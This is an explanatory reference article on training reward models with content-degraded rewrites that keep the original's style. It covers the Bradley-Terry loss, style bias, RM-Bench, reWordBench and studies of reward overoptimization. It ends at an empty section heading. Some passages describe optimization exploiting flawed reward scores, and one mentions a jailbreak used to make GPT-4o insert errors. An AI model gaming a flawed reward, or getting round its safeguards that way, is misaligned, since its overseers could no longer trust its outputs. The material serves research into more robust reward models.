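# Training reward models on answers whose content has been made worse while the style stays the same

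## How reward models learn from preference pairs, and how style gets mistaken for quality

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers to a prompt, or picks the better of two. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is needed because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives. The proxy can be wrong. For example, a reward model that has learned to give higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers will push every language model trained against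 it toward length and formatting.

One remedy for mistaking style for quality is to have a language model rewrite a good answer so that its content gets worse while its style stays the same. The reward model is then trained to rank the rewrite below the original.

### Training on preference pairs

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that shorter wavelengths scatter more. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, marks the first as better.

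To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal representation at the end of an answer into a single number, r. That number means nothing alone. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

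Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives A a 0.82 probability of winning. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. Training pushes on the score gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that a reward model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore change it very little.

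Another design compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RRM*, use a pairwise model of this kind, which takes the prompt and both answers as one text and outputs "A" or "B". The probability of "A" is the estimated probability that the first answer is better. They shuffle the order of the answers at random so that position carries no information. The pairwise design is more flexible because it does not have to give every answer one fixed score, and Liu and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons in which it did better. It is less convenient for choosing among many answers, which takes repeated comparisons. Both designs learn from the same labels, so both can mistake style for quality.

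### What the label leaves out

A preference pair might use the prompt "How many moons does Mars have?" Answer A is "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos, and Phobos orbits closer to the planet." Answer B is "Mars has one moon." The label marks A as better. A is right and B is wrong, but A is also longer, at fourteen words to B's four.

Suppose there are two crude reward models. One gives 1.5 points to any answer free of false statements and zero to the rest. The other gives 0.15 points per word, regardless of accuracy. Both score A exactly 1.5 points above the other answer, so both give a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. Training on this pair alone therefore wouldn't favor the first model over the second.

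More pairs of the same sort would not help. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data are not always enough to determine whether an artifact, meaning a property of the answers that has nothing to do with the prompt, influences the label. Their proof uses the extreme case in which artifact and quality are perfectly correlated. In real data the correlation is imperfect, and pairs in which the shorter answer wins count against a length rule. But Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a model that only counts tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is still right 80% of the time. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree, so a simple cue can look useful by comparison without being very reliable.

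Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such cues in a preference collection used to train many of the best open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The team then tested four reward models trained on this collection and three commercial language models acting as judges. They made the test pairs by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature while trying to hold everything else fixed. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

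Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was only about 15% for list structure, since people liked the lists too, but more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the average correlation between a feature's presence and preference was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. These correlations fit the explanation that the models learned their lean from the training labels, but do not prove it.

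Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RightDiff* that newer reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, can still mistake style for quality. When training rewards only the correct final verdict, they say, a model can still learn that length or formatting predicts the label, and its written reasoning then gives plausible-looking criteria for a choice based on neither accuracy nor relevance.

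### Content, style and the pairs that separate them

A content attribute is a property that makes an answer better or worse for its prompt, such as correctness, completeness or relevance. In the Mars example, the right number of moons is one. A style attribute goes along with preference in the data without making the answer better, as sheer word count does. (Some of A's extra words do carry information, which is the usual reason that length and quality travel together.)

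Whether a feature of an answer counts as style or content depends on the prompt. A table, for example, is content if the user requests one. Chen and colleagues sort the differences between two answers into material and immaterial, and count length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

A style swap is a rewrite that changes style and keeps content. Answer A could become "Two: Phobos (the closer one) and Deimos."

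A tie pair is two answers labeled "equally good", such as A and that seven-word version. It is meant to teach the reward model that the differences between them shouldn't affect the score. Training pushes the predicted probability toward one half, which pulls the two scores together.

A degradation pair consists of an answer and a rewrite that is worse on one content attribute, with the original labeled better. For example, the original might be "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos, and Phobos orbits closer to the planet," and the rewrite "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos, and Deimos orbits closer to the planet." Both are fourteen words long and have the same tone, but the rewrite's last claim is false.

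*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Crome, a method that trains on both degradation pairs and tie pairs. The paper calls content attributes "causal", style attributes "spurious" and tie pairs "neutral augmentations".

The two crude reward models from the Mars example show what the extra pairs add. When two answers tie, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners, and it cannot go below 0.69.

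| Training pair | Loss of the accuracy-only model | Loss of the length-only model |
|---|---|---|
| A labeled better than B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A labeled better than the rewrite with the false claim (degradation pair) | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| A labeled equal to the seven-word version (tie pair) | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The models are indistinguishable on the original pair. On the degradation pair, the length-only model gives both answers the same score, so it does no better than chance. Changing its points per word can't lower that loss, so it would have to start scoring something other than length. Actual rewrites seldom keep the style this constant while making the content worse.

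### Why optimization magnifies a flaw

Even occasional errors in a reward model are a problem, because developers use the model to search for high-scoring answers, and the search finds answers that the model mistakenly scores too high.

The simplest such search is best-of-N selection. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. The language model itself does not change. (In rejection sampling, a close relative, developers go on to fine-tune the language model on the winners.)

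Suppose a reward model scores each answer as its true quality plus a style bonus, where the two are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will then score on average about 2.5 points above the mean, with 1.25 points from quality and 1.25 from style. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will average about 4.6 points above the mean, with 2.3 from quality and 2.3 from style. The part of the winning score that comes from style nearly doubles, even though the reward model is the same.

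In this tidy case quality at least keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it can also fall. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and labeled 100,000 pairs. Proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from synthetic labels of this kind. As Gao and colleagues optimized harder against a proxy, the score from the 6-billion-parameter "gold" model first rose and then declined. For best-of-N the gold score followed the curve

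gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The quantity d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the outputs away from what the language model would ordinarily produce. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimization beyond that point does harm. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

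Gao and colleagues note that independent bell-curve noise cannot produce such a decline, so the proxies' errors must have had some other form. They may have come from a feature that rises with quality in ordinary answers but lowers it in extreme ones. Length could be such a feature, because a little more detail usually helps, while a great deal of padding makes the point hard to find. However, the experiment did not isolate style, so it is evidence about flawed scores in general.

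More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The largest true gain they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when every label agreed with the gold model. Because the gains grow so slowly, it seems worth asking what a reward model learns from each pair, as well as how many pairs it is trained on.

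### RewardBench and reWordBench

Researchers in this area mostly report results on two benchmarks. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two answers, on pairs whose labels people have verified. Random guessing gets 50%. Lambert and colleagues divided it into four main parts:

- Chat (358 pairs) tests whether the model can recognize a thorough, correct answer to an open-ended request. Many of the pairs set a strong language model against a much weaker one.
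- Chat-Hard (456 pairs) tests trick questions and subtle differences in instructions. About 70% of it comes from adversarial sets meant to fool AI judges, including pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740 pairs) tests whether the model prefers refusals of dangerous requests, and also whether it prefers real answers to harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
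- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against code with bugs, and correct mathematical solutions against faulty ones.

reWordBench measures how far that accuracy drops when the same items undergo changes that should leave the ranking alone. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, apply 28 transformations. Some wrap the text in a template, for example by putting ten quotation marks on each side. Others imitate everyday noise such as typos, paraphrase or translation into Spanish and back. The rest target one domain, and the most hostile of these adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one. Descriptions of the benchmark often call the changes meaning-preserving, which is slightly too generous. Deleting a random word can alter the meaning, and Wu and colleagues themselves write "meaning- or ranking-preserving".

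The transformations lowered the Chat-Hard accuracy of a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way from 70.6% to 54.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some leading models fell well below 50% on particular transformations.

RewardBench's mathematics items also have a formatting flaw. The correct solution always gives the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could get every item right from the formatting alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats as one of their transformations, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%. A high Reasoning score on RewardBench can therefore come partly from the kind of shortcut that robust training is supposed to remove, and the score is more informative alongside the reWordBench result.

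## Sensitivity to content and indifference to style are separate requirements

Responding to content and ignoring style are different properties, and a reward model can have one without the other. For example, if a reward model gives every answer the same score, length and formatting don't affect its scores, but it is useless because it scores right and wrong answers alike.

Sensitivity means that the score changes when content quality changes. Let y be an answer to a prompt x, and let y⁻ be a rewrite that is worse on one content attribute but has the same style. A sensitive reward model satisfies

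r(x, y) − r(x, y⁻) > 0

Invariance means that the score stays put when only style changes. If yˢ is a style swap of y, an invariant reward model satisfies

r(x, y) − r(x, yˢ) = 0

No real model is completely indifferent to style. The answers a reward model has to compare usually differ in both style and content, so the practical test is whether a change of style moves the score less than an error in content does.

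The Mars example illustrates all four combinations. One of the two crude reward models gave 1.5 points to any answer free of false statements, and the other gave 0.15 points per word. A third model adds their scores, and the fourth is the constant scorer. The table shows how many points the fourteen-word answer loses under each model when a rewrite inserts the false claim about Deimos, and when a style swap cuts the answer to seven words.

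| Reward model | Points lost for the false claim | Points lost for the shorter wording | Sensitive | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Accuracy plus length | 1.5 | 1.05 | yes | no |
| Same score for everything | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| Length only | 0 | 1.05 | no | no |

The accuracy-plus-length model does exactly as well as the accuracy-only model on the degradation pair. But it scores the true seven-word answer 2.55 and a false eighteen-word answer 2.70, so enough padding outweighs the error.

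### What each kind of training pair can fix

The following toy model is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Suppose a reward model computes

r = a × content + b × style

where content and style are numbers that describe an answer, and training chooses the weights a and b. In every ordinary preference pair, one answer leads by 1 on both, and annotators choose it 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when sigmoid(a + b) = 0.9, which means a + b = ln 9 = 2.20. Nothing in the data settles how to divide the 2.20 between content and style, which is the ambiguity that Liu and colleagues proved in *RRM*.

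Adding degradation pairs to the ordinary pairs determines both a and b. The answers in a degradation pair differ by 1 in content and by 0 in style. If the labels favor the original 90% of the time, the best fit has sigmoid(a) = 0.9, so a = 2.20, and the ordinary pairs then force b to be 0. Adding tie pairs instead gives the same values. Their answers differ by 1 in style and by 0 in content, and the best fit to the "equally good" label has sigmoid(b) = 0.5, so b = 0, and the ordinary pairs then force a to be 2.20.

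So in the simplest case, either kind of pair is enough if the training data also includes ordinary pairs. The constant scorer, with a = 0 and b = 0, would fit tie pairs alone perfectly.

Tie pairs and degradation pairs constrain the weights differently once there is more than one style feature. Let length have weight b₁ and formatting have weight b₂, and let the better answer in ordinary pairs lead by 1 on both of these as well as on content. The ordinary pairs then fix only the total, a + b₁ + b₂ = 2.20. If the tie pairs vary length but never formatting, they set b₁ to 0 and leave a + b₂ = 2.20, so the model can still reward formatting in place of content. Degradation pairs set a to 2.20 whatever the style features are, including ones that nobody has thought of. But combined with the ordinary pairs, they fix only the sum of the style weights, b₁ + b₂ = 0. A model with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1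 satisfies that while rewarding length and penalizing formatting. Adding both tie pairs and degradation pairs to the ordinary pairs fixes all three weights.

Degradation pairs can also overcorrect. Their labels are close to certain because a language model has broken one answer on purpose, whereas annotators comparing two ordinary answers often disagree. If the degradation labels are 99% certain, the best fit is a = ln 99 = 4.60. The ordinary pairs still require a + b = 2.20, so b = −2.40 and the model penalizes style. Tie pairs pull b back toward 0, but no values of a and b fit all three kinds of pair exactly. With equal numbers of each, training settles on a compromise of a = 2.93 and b = −0.16.

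All of this assumes that the rewrite keeps the original's style. If the rewrite unintentionally loses 1 unit of style along with 1 unit of content, the gap between the two answers is again a + b, and the degradation pair is no better than the ordinary pairs at separating content from style. Losing half a unit of style does no harm when the labels are 90% reliable, but when they are 99% reliable it doubles the overcorrection, to b = −4.80.

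The toy model is extreme in that its ordinary pairs never separate content from style. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a less extreme case, in which a hidden common cause makes good content and length tend to occur together, and human preference depends on content alone. The simulated reward model receives an exact measure of length but only a noisy measure of content. Ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero. Length gets that weight because it carries some of the information about quality that the noisy measure misses. Real reward models are probably in much the same position, since an answer's length is much easier to measure than its correctness.

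### Older evidence that one property can cost the other

Researchers found both failures in other language systems before reward models became common. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested chat systems that answered technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. They made some edits to the user's message that should not change the reply, such as paraphrases, swapped neighboring words and grammar mistakes, and others that should, such as adding "not" to the main verb or replacing a word with its antonym.

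One dialogue system met neither requirement, because it reacted to paraphrasing and overlooked a reversal of meaning. Niu and Bansal scored its replies by how well their technical verbs matched those in the real reply, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The system normally scored 5.94 out of 100. It scored 4.25 when the message it was answering was paraphrased by machine, and 6.06 when the message was negated, which was not a statistically significant change from normal. In a separate task, two chat programs work together to find the one entry that their databases share. A different system completed 94% of these dialogues with real sentences and 95% after Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names of relevant entities with random words.

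Training repaired each failure. For the paraphrases, Niu and Bansal trained the system on paraphrased messages with the original reply as the right answer, and the score recovered to 5.89. For negation, they used a loss that made the original reply less likely after the altered message than after the real one, much as a degradation pair pushes two scores apart. The score on negated messages then fell, as intended, to 5.01, while the score on normal messages held at 6.07. However, human judges preferred the untrained system's replies in 41% of comparisons and the negation-trained system's in 34%. The experiment shows that one system can have both failures, but not whether fixing one makes the other worse.

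*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that training models that recognize handwritten digits to ignore small changes can make them miss changes that matter. Engineers had been training such models to give the same answer whenever an image changed by less than a fixed amount, assuming such small changes could not matter. But the number of altered pixels is a poor guide to meaning. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, and a model guaranteed to give the same answer across changes of that size will still answer "3".

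To measure this, Tramèr and colleagues wrote an algorithm that takes a digit, finds the most similar image of a different digit, and moves the first toward the second within a set limit. They also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled the results. One of the tested models had a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel could alter its answer. The proof was correct, but the model sometimes also kept its answer when a change made people see a different digit. On 100 images from the algorithm, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the people 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

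On the algorithm-made images that had changed people's minds, an ordinary network with no robustness training agreed with people 51% of the time, while five robust models agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images narrowed the gap, but the models trained against large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

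The fault lay in assuming that certain changes preserve meaning, and tie pairs depend on the same assumption. Suppose, in the toy model, that the longer answer in every tie pair has also lost 0.3 units of content, but the pair is still labeled a tie. The best fit to these pairs and the ordinary ones is then a = 1.69 and b = 0.51. The training was meant to remove the style weight, but it leaves some of it in place and weakens the content weight.

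Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar trade-off in text. They used BERT, a small language model, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They considered two attacks. The first replaces any number of words with synonyms to try to change the model's answer. The second replaces a single word with its antonym to try to keep the answer the same when it should change. The standard defense, SAFER, swaps in random synonyms during training. They compared it with a method that uses both kinds of edit, moving the model's internal representation of a sentence toward that of its synonym version and away from that of its antonym version.

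| Training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37% | 57% | 84% |
| Synonyms only (SAFER) | 11% | 63% | 84% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 26% | 34% | 85% |

Synonym training with SAFER made BERT much less likely to change its prediction when words were replaced with synonyms, but somewhat more likely to miss the change in meaning when they were replaced with antonyms. The second effect was larger for RoBERTa, a related model, where the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. Training on both kinds of edit beat normal training on both tests, but kept less than half of SAFER's protection against synonym attacks. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a standard test set would not have revealed these differences.

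The trade-off does not always occur. A second defense in the same experiments, which trains on successful synonym attacks, lowered the synonym rate to 22% and left the antonym rate at 57%. On a different task, spotting duplicate questions, it lowered both rates for BERT. When the attacker added or removed a "not" instead of using antonyms, SAFER caused harm on the duplicate-question task but no significant harm on the sentence task. These results suggest that invariance training can reduce sensitivity, and that the damage depends on which edits the training treats as harmless. The experiments used small classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a modern reward model.

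### How RM-Bench tests both properties together

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark that crosses errors in content with changes of style. In one example, a reward model scored one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to the correct version, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". When the wrong version also had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66. The extra clause raised the score by 0.19, much more than the 0.01 by which the error had lowered it.

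The benchmark has four domains, and the wrong answers come from different places in each:

- Chat (129 items) uses factual questions. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the team then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make it insert factual errors. People checked both versions.
- Math (529) and Code (228) use GPT-4o's own mistakes. The team sampled several answers to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect, according to the known solution or to automatic tests of the code.
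- Safety (441) sets refusals of harmful requests against compliance, and helpful replies to harmless but alarming-sounding requests against needless refusals.

Only the Chat items therefore contain planted errors. The Math and Code items contain natural ones, and a high overall score reflects both.

Each answer then appears in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarized that version to make a concise one. Pairing each style of correct answer with each style of wrong answer gives nine comparisons per item. In the Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal comparisons the styles match, and in the Hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward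 model that relies on content will score well on all three groups, while one that relies on length or Markdown will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

Normal accuracy thus mainly measures sensitivity to content, and the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy measures how much style affects the model's choices. These measures separate the two requirements imperfectly. In Chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a model that favors length is biased toward the wrong answer even when the styles are supposed to match. The concise Chat answers average only 40 tokens, so they must lose some content as well as style.

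Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The model with the highest average scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where guessing would score 50%. (The paper's abstract gives 46.6% as an average, but it is the Hard figure.) On the Hard comparisons in Math, it scored 28.4%. With equal weights on content and style (a = b = 1.10), the toy model assigns the better answer probabilities of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50 in the three conditions. The match is partly luck, since RM-Bench counts rankings and not probabilities, but it suggests that style affected these models' scores about as much as content did.

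There is some evidence that RM-Bench is useful in practice. Across language models trained against four of the reward models, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with performance on math, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, neither correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51).

### Where reward models stand now

Scores have risen a lot since 2024, though unevenly. The largest gains in the table below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models. Its developers collected public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, had people verify some of them, and used the verified pairs to guide AI annotators in filtering and relabeling the rest. The Qwen3-4B row comes from a baseline that *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained in the ordinary way.

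| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested 2024) | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training (2026) | 69.0 | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
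| The same, with 40 million pairs | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The best of these models has nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard. It was trained on a very large amount of carefully labeled data, produced mostly by correcting existing pairs rather than writing new answers. Quantity alone was not enough, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an early version of the project brought no improvement over the starting model. The underlying language model also matters. The Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B versions are about the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet their scores on Hard differ by 16 points. The Qwen3-4B row shows that ordinary training on a smaller dataset still produces the old gap between Easy and Hard.

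SOLAR, a chat model that the RM-Bench team used as a reward model, shows the reverse pattern: it does better when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, as the toy model does when b is negative. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same lean in much stronger models. The paper compares three kinds of solution to grade-school math problems: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 words, and a correct one padded to about 480 words. An unbiased reward model should score each correct solution above the incorrect one equally often. An older model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one far more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models did so less often when it was padded, so they sometimes scored a wrong answer above a wordy right one. The four newer models tested included the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models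 in the table above that were trained on 26 million pairs. On RM-Bench those three lean the other way, scoring 10 to 36 points higher on Easy than on Hard. Whether a reward model overvalues or undervalues length can therefore depend on the material, and a good Hard score does not establish invariance in general.

*RightDiff* tries to teach the distinction between content and style explicitly. Chen and colleagues train a judge to write out its reasoning in four steps. The judge lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, checks both answers against each criterion, and then names a winner. A much larger model wrote the training examples. When drafting the criteria, it saw only the list of differences, not the answers, so that it could not invent criteria to justify a favorite. In the reinforcement learning that follows,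 a judgment earns a reward only if it picks the right winner, and the size of the reward depends on how well the listed differences match reference reasons.

The 8-billion-parameter version of RightDiff scores 76.1% on RM-Bench, with 73.1% on Chat, 75.9% on Math, 63.2% on Code and 92.4% on Safety. Chen and colleagues call this the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which had reported 92.8% with a model of the same size. That comparison would have been uneven, because RightDiff was trained on about 55,000 pairs and Skywork-Reward-V2 on 26 million. Chen and colleagues also don't report separate scores for Easy, Normal and Hard, so it is unclear how much of the 76.1% comes from better resistance to style.

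Their ablation, in which they retrained the judge with parts of the method removed, is more informative. Starting from the same initial judge, they rewarded only the correct final verdict:

| Version of the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
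| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer more often. This is good evidence that a reward model can improve on ordinary comparisons while relying more on shortcuts. The last column is weaker evidence because an AI model wrote the reference reasons, and the full version of RightDiff was trained to match reasons of that kind.

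Relevance is a content attribute that RM-Bench leaves largely untested. A reward model can judge it only by comparing the answer with the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much reward models for mathematics use the prompt. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose the best. Average accuracy over four test sets was 66.5% when the reward model saw the question and 66.1% when it saw only the solutions.

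Deleting the question lowered accuracy only slightly, but the reward model hadn't raised it much to begin with. Accuracy without any selection was 64.4%, so deleting the question removed about a fifth of the gain. With a weaker language model and a different reward model choosing among eight solutions, selection raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. Deleting the question lowered it to 32.2%, removing more than a quarter of the gain.

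Showing the wrong question lowered accuracy far more than showing none. When Xu and colleagues paired the solutions with questions from other problems, accuracy in the second setup fell to 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones, while keeping the solution the same, changed the scores more than deleting or shuffling the questions did, especially on grade-school problems.

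Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models' scores depend more on whether a text is consistent than on whether its reasoning is right for the problem. The deletion result fits that conclusion, although a worked solution usually repeats the key facts of its problem, so a reader could often spot a bad one without seeing the question. The result with altered numbers fits it less well. A solution to one problem is a bad answer to another, so a reward model that is sensitive to relevance should change its score when the question changes.

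## What counts as a content-degrading counterfactual, and how it differs from other deliberately worse answers

A degradation pair separates content from style only if the rewrite makes the content worse and leaves the style unchanged. Most ways of producing a bad answer change the style too. For example, a weak language model's answer is often shorter, clumsier and less accurate, so a reward model that learns to give it a lower score could be responding to any of those differences.

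A content-degrading counterfactual is a rewrite that meets stricter conditions than other deliberately worse answers. It responds to the same prompt as the original and is worse on one content attribute, but its style and other content attributes are unchanged. Because the developer asked for the worse version, nobody has to compare the two answers to find out which is better.

In symbols, let C₁, …, Cₖ be the content attributes that matter for a prompt x, and let S stand for all the style attributes. The rewrite y⁻ is a content-degrading counterfactual of y on the attribute Cⱼ if

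Cⱼ(y⁻) < Cⱼ(y), Cᵢ(y⁻) = Cᵢ(y) for every other i, and S(y⁻) = S(y)

The label "y is better" then follows, as long as more of Cⱼ makes an answer to x better. The original only has to be better than its rewrite, so it need not be a good answer.

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" The table shows an answer and three attempts to damage it.

| Attribute lowered | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
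| None (original) | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, and stretchy gluten traps the gas in bubbles. | 19 |
| Correctness | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon monoxide, and stretchy gluten traps the gas in bubbles. | 19 |
| Completeness | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide. | 11 |
| Relevance | Yeast feeds on sugars in the wine and releases carbon dioxide, and sturdy corks trap the gas in bottles. | 19 |

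The correctness rewrite comes close to the ideal, since it changes one word and nothing about the style.

The completeness rewrite is also eight words shorter, so a reward model could learn from it to prefer longer answers, which is the bias the training is meant to remove. Padding the ending to "carbon dioxide, a colorless gas that people also breathe out" could restore the length to 19 words. But the padding doesn't help answer the question, so it also makes the answer less relevant.

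Relevance is the hardest of the three to isolate. Every statement in the relevance rewrite is true of sparkling wine, but the rewrite no longer explains anything about bread, so it is also less complete. This is hard to avoid because, at a fixed length, off-topic material replaces on-topic material. The vocabulary also changes, so a reward model could learn to score answers by whether they contain words from the prompt, such as "dough", rather than by whether they address the question.

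### The assumptions behind Crome

Srivastava and colleagues base Crome on a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first helps to determine the second. The graph links a prompt Q, an answer A, the answer's content attributes C(A), its style attributes SP(A) and the true reward R*. It rests on these premises:

1. The properties of an answer divide into content attributes and style attributes. The content attributes are few. The style attributes are numerous, and nobody has a full list of them.
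2. The prompt determines which content attributes matter.
3. The true reward depends only on the prompt and the content attributes, so R* = f*(Q, C(A)). For someone who already knows the prompt and the content attributes, the style carries no further information about the reward.
4. This relation is stable. It would be the same if different labelers judged the answers or different models wrote them.
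5. The correlations between style and reward are not stable, because they come from outside causes that can change.

The skill of the model that wrote an answer might affect both its accuracy and its formatting. Suppose a dataset mixes answers from a strong model, which are accurate and neatly formatted, with answers from a weak model, which are neither. Neat formatting then predicts the label, but it would not in a dataset where both models format their answers equally well.

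If the premises hold, a reward model that follows content will keep working when the labelers or the models change. Developers also don't need to know which style attributes a reward model might exploit, because they can edit the content attributes, which are few enough to list. This is the main advantage of Crome's approach over methods that correct for length or another known bias.

The second premise is partly testable. Srivastava and colleagues describe the graph as conceptual, and in practice a rewriting model names five content attributes for each prompt. If the prompt determines the attributes, different rewriting models should name the same ones. On 50 prompts, Srivastava and colleagues compared lists from Gemini 2.0 Flash, their main rewriting model, with lists from the smaller Gemma 3 27B. One AI judge counted an average of 3.7 shared attributes out of five, and another counted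 3.5. On average, the two models agreed on most attributes but differed on more than a quarter of them.

The third premise is the most questionable, and its meaning depends on what R* is. The graph labels it "human labelled or ground truth reward", but these are different things. If R* is the human label, the premise is a claim about people, and there is evidence against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators favored answers with lists, and that a separate group of people usually did too. If R* is the true quality of an answer, the premise is close to a definition of "style". One could defend the human version by arguing that lists make an answer clearer and that clarity is content. But any feature people like could be made to count as content in the same way, so the premise would rule nothing out.

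The fourth premise is also doubtful as a description of labelers, who often disagree. But degradation pairs require only a weaker premise, that quality rises with the one attribute the rewrite lowers. Two people may disagree about whether a complete answer is better than a friendly one and still agree that a friendly answer gets worse when it loses half of its information.

### Why a rewrite only approximates a counterfactual

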